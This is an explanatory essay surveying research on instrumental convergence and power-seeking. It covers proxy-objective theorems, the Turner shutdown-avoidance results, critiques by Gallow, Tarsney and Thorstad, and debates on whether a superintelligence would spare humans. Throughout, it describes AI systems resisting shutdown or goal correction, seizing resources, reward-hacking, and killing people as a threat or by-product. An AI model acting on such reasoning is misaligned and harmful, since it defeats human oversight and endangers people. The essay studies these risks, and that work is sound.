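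Bostrom accepts that acquiring resources is not always worthwhile. An agent may lack the technology to gather them efficiently or turn them into anything useful. It may also face other agents of similar power, or arrive after they have secured the available resources. He thinks that powerful rivals complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands.

### Indifference to a region

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts the argument in mathematical form. Its model divides the universe into separate regions, with people living in one of them. An agent acts in every region, and its actions can consume resources or produce resources for use in other regions.

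Suppose the agent is indifferent to the people's region but can gather resources there without using up more than it gains, and could do better elsewhere with these resources than without them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy then involves gathering at least some resources in the people's region. This holds even if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the region's condition makes less difference to the agent's utility than the resources do.

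In a toy version of the model, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in every region except the people's, and it is indifferent to what that region contains. As long as the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the people's region has bits, the agent burns all of the people's bits or all but one. If it also values 1s in the people's region, it burns bits there or turns them into 1s until at most one 0 remains, so people who wanted a more complicated pattern would probably not get it.

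The agent in this model always finds the best strategy, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the results may have little bearing on which strategies a real, limited system would discover. The theorems are more informative about what a system would do if it could find the best strategy.

### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

The best-known theorem about omitted values comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020), which examines what happens when designers give a system an objective that includes only some of the things people care about.

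In the model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). People want more of each one, so their utility U(s) rises with every attribute. But resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of any attribute uses up some of the available resources. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor bᵢ. The system's objective, called the proxy, depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. The system changes the world gradually to push the proxy as high as possible.

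Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then go up, so the state would not be final. The system would lower the omitted attribute because this frees resources without lowering the proxy, even if it had no goal of reducing that attribute.

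This proof assumes only that the proxy keeps rising with the named attributes and that a limit makes everything compete for resources. It does not use people's utility function, so the same reasoning applies to a system that maximises something people don't value, such as digits of pi, provided that it draws on the same limited resources. Such a system's objective omits all L of the attributes people care about.

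An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state may not even be a bad one. In the energy example, the floor is zero units, and how bad that is depends on whether the villagers can live without electricity. Their main theorem identifies when the loss has no limit. It has two conditions:

- **Bounded good states.** For every level of utility u, the set of possible states that people rate at u or better must be compact. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u.
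- **A low floor.** At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Under these conditions, optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough brings people's utility down to u or below, however low u is. Among all the possible states that people rate at u or better, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the system can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a named one. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state in the set, so people must rate it below u. The result holds for any optimisation method. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the set of states that people rate at u or better is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that the system can maximise while people's utility keeps returning to at least u.

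Diminishing returns are often enough to produce compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), the extra utility per unit of resources spent on it. If this falls towards zero as each attribute grows, and some technical assumptions hold, the compactness condition is met. For example, the first lamp in a dark house is worth far more than the thousandth, which is worth almost nothing, but a system that maximizes the number of lamps will keep giving up heating to add more.

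Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is therefore 20, with every attribute at 5. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers give the system a proxy goal that includes only revenue and engagement. As the system pursues this proxy, total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. A system that weighs revenue and engagement equally ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, a total of 14.1. In the researchers' calculations, people ended up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the proxy included.

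### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up can help, given some extra assumptions about the shapes of U and C. One is to make the system keep every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain on a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, because nothing else that people care about has changed. In the energy example, the system would have to manage with its original 20 units. But a real system would have to avoid affecting a very large number of things that nobody has listed for it.

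The other remedy is to let people intervene at regular intervals, either to change the proxy or to switch the system off. On its own, this guarantees nothing, because a wasteful system might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on its proxy before anyone could react. The best protection against the worst case is therefore to switch the system off immediately, which means getting no benefit from it.

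The guarantee requires an efficient system, one that reduces an omitted attribute only when this frees resources for a named one. If people name the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that moment, gains on the proxy are real gains as long as the changes are small enough. People can then choose a new proxy before the world has changed too much, provided the system works slowly enough for them to keep up. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If people repeatedly name the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity while the system holds all the others constant, the process converges on the best state available to them.

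Regular intervention also requires a system that lets people change its objective. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume corrigibility in their model, but by Bostrom's argument, an indifferent system has a reason to resist correction. Their proof therefore shows what correction can achieve once a system is corrigible, but not how to make it corrigible.

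### Later work on the theorem

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the theorem's model to systems whose goals include every attribute people care about, and still finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic. In a separate illustration, the state that scores highest on the proxy is the one people rate lowest. Weak optimisation of this proxy has erratic effects, but strong optimisation reliably ends in that worst state.

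*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the theorem to an economy in which people need two goods and an advanced AI system maximises consumption of only one. The other good uses resources and adds nothing to the system's objective, so the system cuts that good's production to the minimum. If the good is fresh water or oxygen, people die. In a second case, nobody yet has the technology to produce one good without the other. The system then can't exchange one attribute for another, as the theorem assumes it can, and people are safe until the technology arrives.

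The original model also leaves out prices. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) considers an AI system that runs productive capacity for an owner and can divert some of it to its own objective. Market prices affect how much incentive the system has to do this, so the extent of the conflict depends partly on the surrounding economy.

Other researchers have found conditions under which optimising the wrong thing does little or no harm. They study Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which too much optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. *Take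 Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a third, benign form, in which extreme values of the goal itself are more common than extreme gaps, so a very high score usually still indicates something good. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the earlier assumption that the gap is independent of the goal. They find that this does not change the nature of the effect when extremes of both the gap and the goal are rare.

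The weak form is the closest this literature comes to a neutral result, since further optimisation neither helps nor harms people. But this result follows from assumptions about how errors in a measure are distributed. When a system can raise its score only by using resources people need, further optimisation harms them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result leaves it unclear whether such catastrophes would be easy to avoid. Their model includes something close to a fully orthogonal goal, a reward function that contains no information about people's preferences or the environment, which a neural network with random settings could supply. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and do little damage. But a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function would rearrange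 the world to score highly on it, and in the model almost every such arrangement is worth close to nothing to people.

Neither robot has any information about what people want, so the difference in harm comes entirely from competence. The result assumes that the present world is far better for people than most of the worlds a powerful optimiser might create. That is plausible because people need a narrow range of temperatures and a steady supply of food and oxygen. Marklund and colleagues conclude that if the objective depends only on outcomes and stays fixed, avoiding catastrophe requires limits on the system's capabilities. Under the conditions of their model, the right limit also makes the system useful, because the system can then improve on the present world but cannot push its objective to the extreme.

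## Do most possible goals lead to seeking power?

The paperclip maximizer and the pi calculator are hand-picked examples with open-ended goals that more resources always help achieve. If such goals were rare, the argument from shared resources would matter much less. One way to find out how common they are is to imagine picking a goal blindly, without considering people, and ask what a capable system would do to achieve it.

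The usual answer is that an AI with a randomly chosen goal would probably seek power. This can mean that most possible goals favour keeping options open, and researchers have proved versions of that claim. It can also mean that most possible goals favour taking power away from people. This much stronger claim rests mainly on philosophical argument, with proofs only for special cases such as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of separate regions. Even if both claims are true, whether the goals of trained AI systems resemble randomly chosen ones is still an empirical question.

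### One outcome or three

Suppose the villagers ask the system that runs the computing centre to shut down permanently. Only one outcome is possible if it complies, whereas if it keeps running, it can choose later among three ways of using its time.

```
Choice
├── Shut down ─────── machines off
└── Keep running ──┬─ digits of pi
                   ├─ prime numbers
                   └─ weather forecasts
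```

We know only that the system's goal ranks the four final outcomes without ties. Of the 24 possible rankings, six put "machines off" at the top, and the other 18 make it better to keep running.

The reason is a symmetry. Take any goal that favours shutting down, such as one that scores the four outcomes 10, 6, 3 and 1, from top to bottom. Swapping the scores of "machines off" and "digits of pi" gives another possible goal, which favours keeping running. Every goal that favours shutting down has such a partner, so goals that favour shutting down cannot be in the majority. Swapping the "machines off" score with the score for prime numbers or weather forecasts gives two more partners, which explains the ratio of three to one.

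The system doesn't need a survival instinct for this to work. The diagram also contains nothing about harming anyone.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. The system follows an optimal policy, which collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by the factor γ.

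They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person in chains has little of it. The power of a state s is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total discounted reward the system could collect from s onwards under a given reward function R, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the system has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly an average per step. In the village example, suppose each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Shutting down then gives the system a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, while keeping the machines running gives it 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

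These numbers depend on how likely each reward function is. If we were sure that the system valued only being off, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues address this by considering every rearrangement of the same rewards among the states. Suppose the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, with the same structure but different states. Then at least as many rearrangements give more power to the larger set of options as to the smaller one. Under a further condition on the environment, at least as many rearrangements also make the action leading to the larger set optimal as make the other action optimal.

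The result about shutdown concerns systems that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. For any particular resting place, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal for such a system to end up somewhere else. A system that has been shut down can never reach another resting place, so if there are several others, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, a player about to meet a ghost can turn towards it and die, or turn away and keep thousands of possible futures open. Turning away is optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real score.

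The theorem doesn't cover everything people might call power-seeking. It suggests that an optimal robot will tend not to smash a vase immediately, because that would close off options, so a preference for open options can protect things as well as threaten them. In some environments, the option with more power is also not the best one for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one route leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the more powerful route is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. (Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the same example.) This can happen because power is an average across goals, and a few goals that gain a lot can raise it even if most lose a little.

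### Systems that don't find the best plan

Real systems rarely find optimal policies, which limits what the theorem can predict. Some policy would lead any reader to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that every reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power relative to the policies that a system knows, so a limited system can gain power just by learning. In their example, a system faces five possible end states, two of which it can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, its power is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reliably reach the other three states, and 5/6 when it can reach all five.

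A later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that agents act optimally. It considers any decision rule with an adjustable setting, such as a goal. Such a rule is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger one. For most settings, a retargetable rule leads to the larger set.

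One of their examples is a rule that does no planning. It has a setting from 1 to 6, and it chooses A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, so if B keeps more options open than A, most settings lead to the choice that keeps more options open. The theorem does not apply to a "stubborn" rule that chooses A whatever the setting, because that rule is not retargetable. The theorem therefore depends on how easily a system's choices could have been different, rather than on how clever the system is. If a training method produced cooperative goals however developers varied the details, it would resemble the stubborn rule.

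### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent has desires and that they are drawn at random. He represents them with a function that assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, including which choice the agent makes. The numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.

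An agent with desires like these is equally likely to prefer either of two options, provided that their expected consequences differ. If the computing centre's system had to choose once and for all between shutting down and calculating pi for ever, the odds would be even. Keeping running is the better option under most possible goals because the system can then choose between three activities.

Gallow does find a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, but he denies that this is a bias towards survival, resources or power in any ordinary sense. A system whose goal is to calculate pi might prefer not to take time away from its calculations to turn people's atoms into computers. He also thinks that people often confuse the claim that something is useful to have with the claim that it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, yet few try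 to become billionaires, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure.

He also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. If an action leads to outcome i with probability pᵢ, and the utilities of all outcomes follow the same bell curve, the spread of the action's expected utility is proportional to √(Σpᵢ²). This square root is 1 for a guaranteed outcome and 0.5 for an even gamble over four outcomes. The gamble averages good and bad results, so it is seldom the best or worst option. Gallow points out that keeping a new and disruptive system alive may leave more to chance than ending it, so the two biases could pull in opposite directions in the village. Replying to a similar example, he wrote that he had no idea which would be stronger.

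Gallow's assumption that a system's desires about different worlds are independent is open to doubt. A system with a goal such as making paperclips values similar worlds similarly, so learning how much it likes one world tells us a lot about how much it likes others. Gallow responds to doubts about his distribution by asking which other one would make sense of the claim that the desires are random. That is a fair challenge to anyone who talks about "most goals", since the phrase has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to count goals.

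But his results are not very reassuring. He proves that in a one-off decision between n actions, a random agent chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If there are three actions and one of them would be catastrophic for people, the chance of catastrophe is at least 25%. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

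### How to count outcomes

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different problem about counting. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the system can move around in but never leave. Suppose the villagers offer their system ten dreams in place of shutdown. There are now 13 final outcomes, and a dream comes first in 10/13 of the rankings, or about 77%. By the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that most goals favour continuing to run, most goals now favour Dreamland.

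Thorstad sees this as a dilemma for the theorem's defenders. If systems would enter Dreamland, designers can easily remedy shutdown avoidance. If they wouldn't, because a sophisticated system would treat all the dreams as roughly equivalent, then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support.

One answer is to count only the outcomes that the goal distinguishes. A system that cares about the outside world would treat the ten dreams as a single outcome, so the ratio would return to three to one. I think this is the right way to count, but it requires information about the system's goal, and the argument was supposed to work without any.

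Tarsney avoids some of these difficulties by defining power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible goal and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes.

Tarsney proves that if one option allows every lottery that another does, plus some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the wider option. Survival is usually a wider option in this sense, because a surviving agent could still do nothing and get roughly the result it would have got by dying. If the wider option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a general-purpose resource such as money might, the agent chooses it with probability 1. It may also give something up or take some risk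 to get that option. Gallow warns that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without drawbacks, it is trivially useful. Tarsney acknowledges that his results are mathematically elementary, but he thinks they explain what claims about survival, information and resources have in common.

Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will do. His proof works for three or more outcomes. Suppose there are four, and one option lets the agent eliminate an outcome, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/3. Another option lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

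| Agent | Expected utility if it eliminates an outcome | Expected utility if it boosts an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes score 1, one scores 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1, three score 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Unless we know which kind is more common, we can't rank the options by power in a way that predicts which one an agent will choose.

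### Would the system protect its goal?

Gallow's random agents also tend to preserve their desires, as Bostrom expected. But in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In their view, failing to take the means to a goal is irrational only while the agent has that goal. Once a paperclip maximizer stops wanting paperclips, it is not neglecting anything it wants, and changing its goal was not a mistake about means.

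The natural reply, as in the example of Gandhi and the pill, is that the agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now, so it has a reason to refuse. Gallow's calculation assumes that agents judge changes this way. The argument by Southan and colleagues is more persuasive if rationality only requires an agent to pursue the goals it still has.

The timing problem matters a great deal in practice, because a system that doesn't protect its goals would be easier to correct. But it barely affects the argument about resources, since a system that would accept a new goal next year can still take all the electricity now.

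### Taking power from people

Neither the village diagram nor the shutdown theorem requires the system to take anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal systems tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers other agents.

Turner proposed a broader conjecture in the essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." The essay defines a reward function as aligned if people would approve of the effects of every policy that is optimal for it and stays optimal as the system cares more about the future. Alignment in this sense depends on a system's effects, not its intentions. Turner allows for exceptions. A reward function whose only optimal policy is to do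 nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an "evil" one that values harm to people for its own sake is catastrophic even without power-seeking.

The conjecture could mean that most unaligned goals are catastrophic, or only that when a goal without malice leads to catastrophe, power-seeking is usually the reason. Even if only the weaker claim is true, preventing an indifferent system from gaining power would remove most of the danger. Nobody has proved either claim.

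Thorstad argues that the required claim is much stronger than what the theorems establish. An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals. Or it might pursue some power, but not so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly note that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to its rivals' people.

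These examples work less well for indifferent systems. The bank is safe from Thorstad because he cares about things other than money, and a system that gives no weight to people lacks that reason for restraint. Even a little concern may not be enough. In the dam example, the system cared somewhat about the villagers and still left them with only 25 of the 80 units of energy. The examples do show that the argument needs a premise about what the system values besides its main goal, and the usefulness of power cannot establish that premise.

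The argument also needs a reason to think that one party's gain in power is another's loss. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but would defer to anything one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another. At the dam, where all the energy is in use, it is completely rivalrous. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others is useful for most goals.

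He does find that the theorems predict more when a system could gain absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected utility could do better than to have it. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. If a system has a good chance of getting it, ranking intermediate options is mostly no longer a problem, and most goals favour trying unless the attempt would sacrifice a great deal or the alternative is already very good. The prediction is much weaker in a world of many strong actors, where grabbing power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

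Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument. He reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning as two premises: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Sharadin accepts the first premise but doubts the second because of what "promotes" might mean. Putting up an umbrella, for example, promotes the goal of staying dry, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. Some accounts define promotion in terms of probability, and others in terms of how well an action fits a goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind supports the premise about extreme resources.

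Sharadin also notes that philosophers have often used the same kind of argument to reach more optimistic conclusions. On a common reading, Kant argued that people with almost any goals will sometimes need help, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. Whether agents who want the same means cooperate or conflict seems to depend on whether they need each other.

Sharadin's objection is strongest against arguments that rely on an intuitive notion of promotion. Turner's and Tarsney's theorems don't use that notion, because they compare the best choices under different goals. Even if Sharadin is wrong and every system has a reason to acquire extreme resources, other reasons may outweigh it.

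### Are trained goals like random ones?

Developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Gallow finds it plausible that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire, but he sets the point aside. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that real systems' goals are random. His results describe a default that training may or may not remove.

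Thorstad thinks that counting rearranged goals tells us almost nothing about a real system. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of bad rearrangements without making him any more likely to become a criminal. In the same way, he argues, a system with some capacity for moral learning and reasonably good training data isn't merely lucky if it would sooner shut down than disempower humanity. (An earlier version of his paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, was one of the works that prompted Tarsney's.)

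I find this a convincing objection to reading probabilities directly from the theorems. But it does not show that training reliably produces good values, and that claim needs evidence. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model that was no longer among the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, the model refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model can recognise the moral problem, but it is weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task when nobody has pointed the problem out.

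Known training failures suggest that unintended goals are not random either. Thorstad discusses several:

- An agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys as well. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.
- An agent that learned to harvest trees where they were abundant went on chopping as fast as possible elsewhere, until it had deforested its surroundings.
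- An agent whose reward depended on having few visibly dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head so that it could not see them.

Each of these goals is close to the intended one, and a goal picked at random from all possible goals would almost never resemble them. Thorstad stresses that many such examples involve very simple systems, and he expects the errors to become rarer and smaller as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. But a goal that is far from random can still give a system a use for more resources. The key collector, for example, learned its goal in training and could always use another key.

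## Would a much stronger indifferent system leave people alone?

The villagers used 80 of the dam's 100 units of energy, so a system that needed much more than the remaining 20 had to take some of theirs. A system that could build solar collectors in space would have so much more energy available that everything people use would be a tiny fraction of it. Such a system might leave people alone because taking their share would add little.

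To test this idea, suppose that people can't stop the system and have nothing worth selling to it, because it can make anything they offer for less. (The next section covers trade and law in less extreme circumstances.) Suppose also that the system can always use more energy. People are then safe only if the system has its own reason to spare them.

### The sunlight calculation

A sufficiently advanced system might build a Dyson sphere, a set of collectors around the Sun that catch almost all of its light. Earth would go dark and freeze unless the system left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

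The share of sunlight that Earth needs follows from its size and distance. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so at Earth's distance, d = 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres, its light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth has a radius R of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres and intercepts the light that falls on a disc of area πR². Its share is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

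Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to the same share of businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, which is about $77. Arnault could easily send $77 to any stranger who asked, but he would have to want to. Similarly, a system that lets sunlight reach Earth has slightly less energy for everything else, and an indifferent system gets nothing it values in return.

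The gap has to follow Earth around the Sun. If the collectors could not move aside in time, the system would have to keep a ring clear along the whole of Earth's orbit. This ring is 2πd long and 2R wide, so its share of the sphere is 4πdR / 4πd² = R/d, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵. That is roughly 94,000 times as much as the moving gap, and would cost Arnault about $7.2 million. (Both figures treat the Sun as a point. Its disc is about 110 times as wide as Earth, so a gap close to the Sun would have to be much larger to avoid dimming Earth's daylight, though collectors further out could catch the light that missed Earth.)

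Keeping people alive does not have to take all of Earth's sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that everyone together needs 800 gigawatts. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output, although growing food would take much more.

Billionaires do give money away, which is one objection to the comparison. A reader of the forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11 rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. But Bezos presumably cared about the engines, which is Yudkowsky's point. Even if Arnault gave $77 at a time to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of possible causes.

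The argument can be put as an inequality. Let c be the share of its resources that the system gives up by sparing people, and let w be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on all its resources together. If the value of resources is proportional to their amount, the system spares people when

w > c.

A strictly indifferent system has w = 0, so it does not spare people if doing so sets back its goals even slightly. A system with w = 10⁻⁹ would leave the moving gap but not the ring.

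### Why an indifferent system might act early

Nate Soares, who proved the theorem about separate regions with Benson-Tilsen, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence could mine both Earth and the asteroids. He is responding to the common suggestion that it would mine only asteroids, since space has so much more material. As in the theorem, Earth's resources are worth taking whenever they yield more energy than it takes to collect them.

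Using nearby resources also saves time. As the universe expands, distant galaxies become permanently unreachable, so a system that starts sooner can reach more of them. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure in years, that burning the living things on a square metre of the Earth's surface releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. The system could gain this energy only once, so it would matter only if saving about ten days were very important.

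His other reason is that people might be a threat. A civilisation that has just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them indefinitely. In the discussion below the essay, a reader answers that several superintelligent police officers for every person would need little energy compared with what people's bodies use. The threat seems most important while the system is only a little stronger than humanity. Once it is far stronger, both the danger and the resources needed to guard against it become very small. But even a very small danger or use of resources gives a strictly indifferent system a reason to get rid of people.

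Soares uses horses as an example of how the weak survive. Their numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and he attributes the survival of the rest to people who like having horses around. By the same reasoning, people would survive if the system's goals favored having them around, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build a system with such goals.

### Would very slight concern be enough?

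Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objects that this reasoning works only if the system doesn't care about people at all. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that killing everyone would increase a system's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a tiny preference about whether people live would outweigh so small a gain. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

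Christiano thinks the main drawback of sparing people, for such a system, would be delay. A system that built industry as fast as possible would probably wreck the climate and kill many people as a by-product, well before it finished a Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

Ryan Greenblatt makes similar estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expects the delay to reduce the resources the system could eventually reach by well under a billionth. Keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might use about a trillionth of those resources. The table compares these estimates with the earlier calculations.

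| What the system gives up | Approximate cost | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | The Sun's output |
| Enough to keep people as digital copies | 10⁻¹² | All resources it could reach |
| A gap that follows Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The Sun's output |
| Enough to prevent catastrophic damage to Earth | Under 10⁻⁹ | All resources it could reach |
| A clear ring along Earth's orbit | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | The Sun's output |
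| A month's delay, if it discounts the future by 5% a year | 4 × 10⁻³ | The value of its plans |

The last row shows one way slight concern can fail to protect people. Greenblatt points out that an impatient system might lose a lot from even a month's delay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, waiting a month reduces the value of everything the system plans to do by about 0.4%. To accept that loss, it would have to care about people about nine million times as much as it would to leave the moving gap in the sunlight calculation. Slight concern could also fail if several systems were racing each other and none could risk slowing down, or if a system never acted on such a minor priority.

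### A share or an amount

A deeper problem with the inequality is that it treats a system's concern as a fraction, w, and concern may not work that way. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05. Unless variety matters, the shopper buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples.

The same could happen with galaxies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number within reach at about four billion. Suppose that sparing people takes a billionth of the resources a system can reach, and that the system values humanity's survival as much as one entire galaxy. If it could never leave the Milky Way, it would spare people, because that would take only a billionth of a galaxy. If it could reach all four billion galaxies, sparing people would take four of them, and the system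 would let people die even though its concern for them hadn't changed.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, one that leads an agent to give up a small fraction of what it has even after learning that it is extremely rich. He accepts that a system that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people who happen to be there. But people don't generally think that way, and he doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. It is much less clear whether a superintelligence would resemble people in this respect, and several readers thought it would not.

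### Does slight concern have to be of the right kind?

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that giving a system a few human-like values is different from giving it all human values at a low weight. A system might have values resembling curiosity and a wish to conserve nature without valuing human flourishing.

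Even a preference about people can go badly wrong. Suppose a system spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish without safeguards, so humanity would end the first time somebody wished for it. It might preserve the moral outlook of the 2020s forever. Or it might count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

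Other preferences could also distort the system's concern. Many people who want to protect nature would remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and a system that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar improvements to us. In his reply to Christiano, Soares accepts that slight concern for something roughly like humans is moderately likely. But he thinks this concern could lead to an optimised imitation of humanity, which he counts as killing the people alive now. A reader of Greenblatt's post similarly argues that a plush toy can satisfy some of the desire for a pet.

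These examples apply mostly to systems whose goal is for the world to contain a certain kind of thing. A system might instead respect beings that already exist. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that a system trained on human culture might learn to leave others alone. It would not try to create people if there were none, and it would leave a civilisation of octopuses alone too. Greenblatt also thinks that some weight on the actual preferences of existing agents could arise without much deliberate effort, since people have it. One of his readers objects that this generalises from a single example.

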